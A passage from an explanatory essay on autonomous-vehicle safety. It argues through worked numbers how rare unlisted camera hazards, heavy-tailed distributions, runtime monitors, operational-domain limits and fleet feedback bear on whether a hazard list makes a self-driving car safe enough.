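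Some proposed targets are stricter than the European figure. Dong and colleagues cite studies whose targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. If the target were a hundred times stricter than the European figure, the risk from the hypothetical car's listed hazards alone would exceed it.

### Why a small unseen share can still be too large

The calculation above treated all unlisted hazards as equally dangerous, but a few rare and severe ones could matter more than all the others together. Suppose a list omits only one hazard, which a car meets once every 100,000 hours and which kills someone in one of every ten encounters. That is one death per million hours, ten times the European figure. If the car meets ten hazards an hour, this one makes up one encounter in a million, so the list covers 99.9999% of encounters, but the car is still far too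 dangerous.

A team that relied on driving would probably need about 300,000 hours for a 95% chance of encountering this hazard. The 300 hours that were enough to show an unseen share below 0.1% would almost certainly not include it. Weighting the log by severity doesn't help either, because the team can only weight hazards that appear in the log.

Rare hazards can also be dangerous because there are so many of them. Suppose that each step towards rarer situations makes a situation ten times less frequent, but there are ten times as many of them:

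| How often a car meets each situation | Number of situations | Encounters with this group per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 10 | 100 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 100 | 100 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1,000 | 100 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 10,000 | 100 |

Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because the rare cases together carry a large part of the total. Each group here contributes a quarter of the encounters. If a team lists every situation its cars meet, the list grows like this on average:

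| Hours driven | Situations on the list | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 268 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 1,694 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 7,431 | 9% |

After 10,000 hours, the list would be longer than CV-HAZOP, and almost a third of encounters would still involve a new situation. After 100,000 hours, the team would have over 7,000 situations to test and would have seen most of them only once or twice. If the ten most common situations were the only ones, the team would have found nearly all of them in the first 500 hours.

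Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare visual hazards is. It depends partly on how broadly people define a hazard, since a thousand different unusual objects on the road might all fit one entry in the list. But a broad entry reduces the danger only if a system that passes a test with one of these objects also handles the others, and a learned network may not.

### The case for accepting expert analysis

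Rare hazards are also a good reason to use guidewords, because analysts can identify one without waiting years for a car to encounter it.

Testing the death rate directly would be far slower. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 10 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. That would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving day and night, and any important software change could force the manufacturer to start again. A regulator who accepted only direct evidence could therefore approve almost no cars.

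Dong and colleagues propose a partly direct method, which measures how often a learned component will misclassify an input in use. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the chance of an error within each, and weight it by how often inputs from that region occur in operation:

chance of a misclassification = sum over all regions of (chance that an input falls in the region × chance of an error there)

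The formula doesn't need a hazard list. If the weights are right, the result includes errors from hazards nobody has named. But Dong and colleagues estimate the weights from data collected in operation, so a region with no data could get almost no weight. The photograph on the side of a bus would be missing from the calculation for much the same reason it could be missing from a list. They also still rely on hazard analysis, using HAZOP and fault trees to decide how low the error rate has to be.

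Another defence of expert analysis comes from the British legal principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A company must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the benefit. A manufacturer could argue that a year of guideword analysis by nine experts meets this standard.

Whether it does depends on how many severe hazards another month of analysis would add, which the experts' separate notes could help to estimate. A team that relies on the principle therefore still needs to measure the gaps in its hazard list. Meeting the principle also doesn't show that a car is safe enough to sell, because the lowest practicable risk may still be too high.

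### The case against completeness claims in an open world

Loba and colleagues call public roads an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. They conclude that incidents are inevitable. A list from 2015 can't include hazards that didn't exist yet, and a new kind of electric scooter, a new style of road marking or a fashion for reflective coats can create a hazard after the analysts have finished.

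This is a decisive objection to the exhaustiveness claim for a car on public roads. It weakens the adequacy claim less, because that claim allows for unlisted causes and can be given an expiry date. Loba and colleagues still want manufacturers to make safety cases, but to develop the argument together with the car from the earliest stage and to monitor and update it after release.

Lee and colleagues add that developers can't specify a trained system's behaviour in advance, because they discover what it can do only after training it. They write mainly about generative AI, and some of their concerns apply less to cameras. For example, they worry about outside suppliers who update a model without notice, whereas a car manufacturer can freeze its network and test the version it ships. Their point about training still applies to cameras, for example to the program that misses people in front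 of a park.

The objection goes too far if it leads people to treat all incomplete lists as equally bad. A team that has missed one hazard in a hundred and a team that has missed half both have incomplete lists, but their cars may have very different death rates. In the invented example, lowering the unseen share from 5% to 1% prevents two-thirds of the deaths.

### Monitors, ODD limits and field feedback

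Many engineers accept that the list has gaps and try to prevent the resulting failures from causing harm. One way is to use a runtime monitor, which checks the system while the car is driving and restricts it when something looks wrong. Sahu and Carlan use monitors for inputs that their test data don't cover, including defects of unknown classes. They suggest using the failures that get past the monitor to measure the remaining risk.

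If a monitor in the invented car caught nine out of ten serious errors from both listed and unlisted hazards, the total would fall from 5.95 to about 0.6 deaths per 10 million hours, below the European figure. But a monitor may work much better for hazards its designers know about. If it caught nine out of ten errors from listed hazards but only two out of ten from unlisted ones, the total would be about 4.1. A safety case therefore needs a separate figure for how well the monitor handles hazards its designers didn't consider. Engineers could estimate this by testing the monitor on hazards kept from its designers.

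*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a self-parking car that depends heavily on identified hazards. The paper uses hazard analysis and fault trees to find conditions that could make the car miss a pedestrian, such as rain, fog, poor light and a low sun. While the car drives, a probabilistic model combines measurements of these conditions with uncertainty about the network and its data to calculate how far to trust the object detector. On a clear day, a photograph of a person on a van would change none of the environmental measurements, so any warning would have to come from the other parts of the model.

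Limits on the ODD also help with hazards that nobody has listed. A car allowed to drive only in daylight avoids every hazard that occurs only at night, listed or not. A low speed limit makes errors less likely to kill. If slower driving reduced the chance that a serious error is fatal from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the invented car's total would fall to about 0.6, whatever was missing from its list. The slow driverless truck that protects road workers has this advantage.

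The limits have to be sensible, and the car has to detect when it reaches them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined their limits with rules learned from simulated drives. Two of the published rules apply to dim light, heavy rain and a speed of more than 56 km/h, and differ only in visibility. If the rules measure fog by visibility in metres, as the paper's definitions do, the car may drive when visibility is at most 2,615 metres but not when the air is clearer. This is probably an accident of the simulated data, so learned limits need the same scrutiny as a hazard list.

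Driver assistance systems rely on the driver to catch errors. ISO describes a motorway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. There, someone comes to harm only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, another makes the driver camera fail, and the driver is inattentive. If each of these had a 1 in 100 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million. But a low sun ahead can dazzle the road camera and shine on the driver's face at the same time. The driver camera therefore needs its own hazard list, and someone has to compare the two lists for shared causes.

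Field feedback lets a manufacturer add hazards to its list after release, and it works faster with a larger fleet. A car meets the earlier hazard once in 100,000 hours, and one encounter in ten kills someone. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet meets it about once a day, and someone dies about every ten days. A manufacturer that takes two months to find and install a fix would expect about six deaths in that time.

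A fleet of only 1,000 cars would meet the hazard about once in 100 days. If the manufacturer notices the first encounter even when nobody gets hurt, the expected number of deaths during a two-month fix would be 0.06. A small first release therefore limits the harm from a hazard that every other check has missed, but the manufacturer takes longer to learn that the hazard exists.
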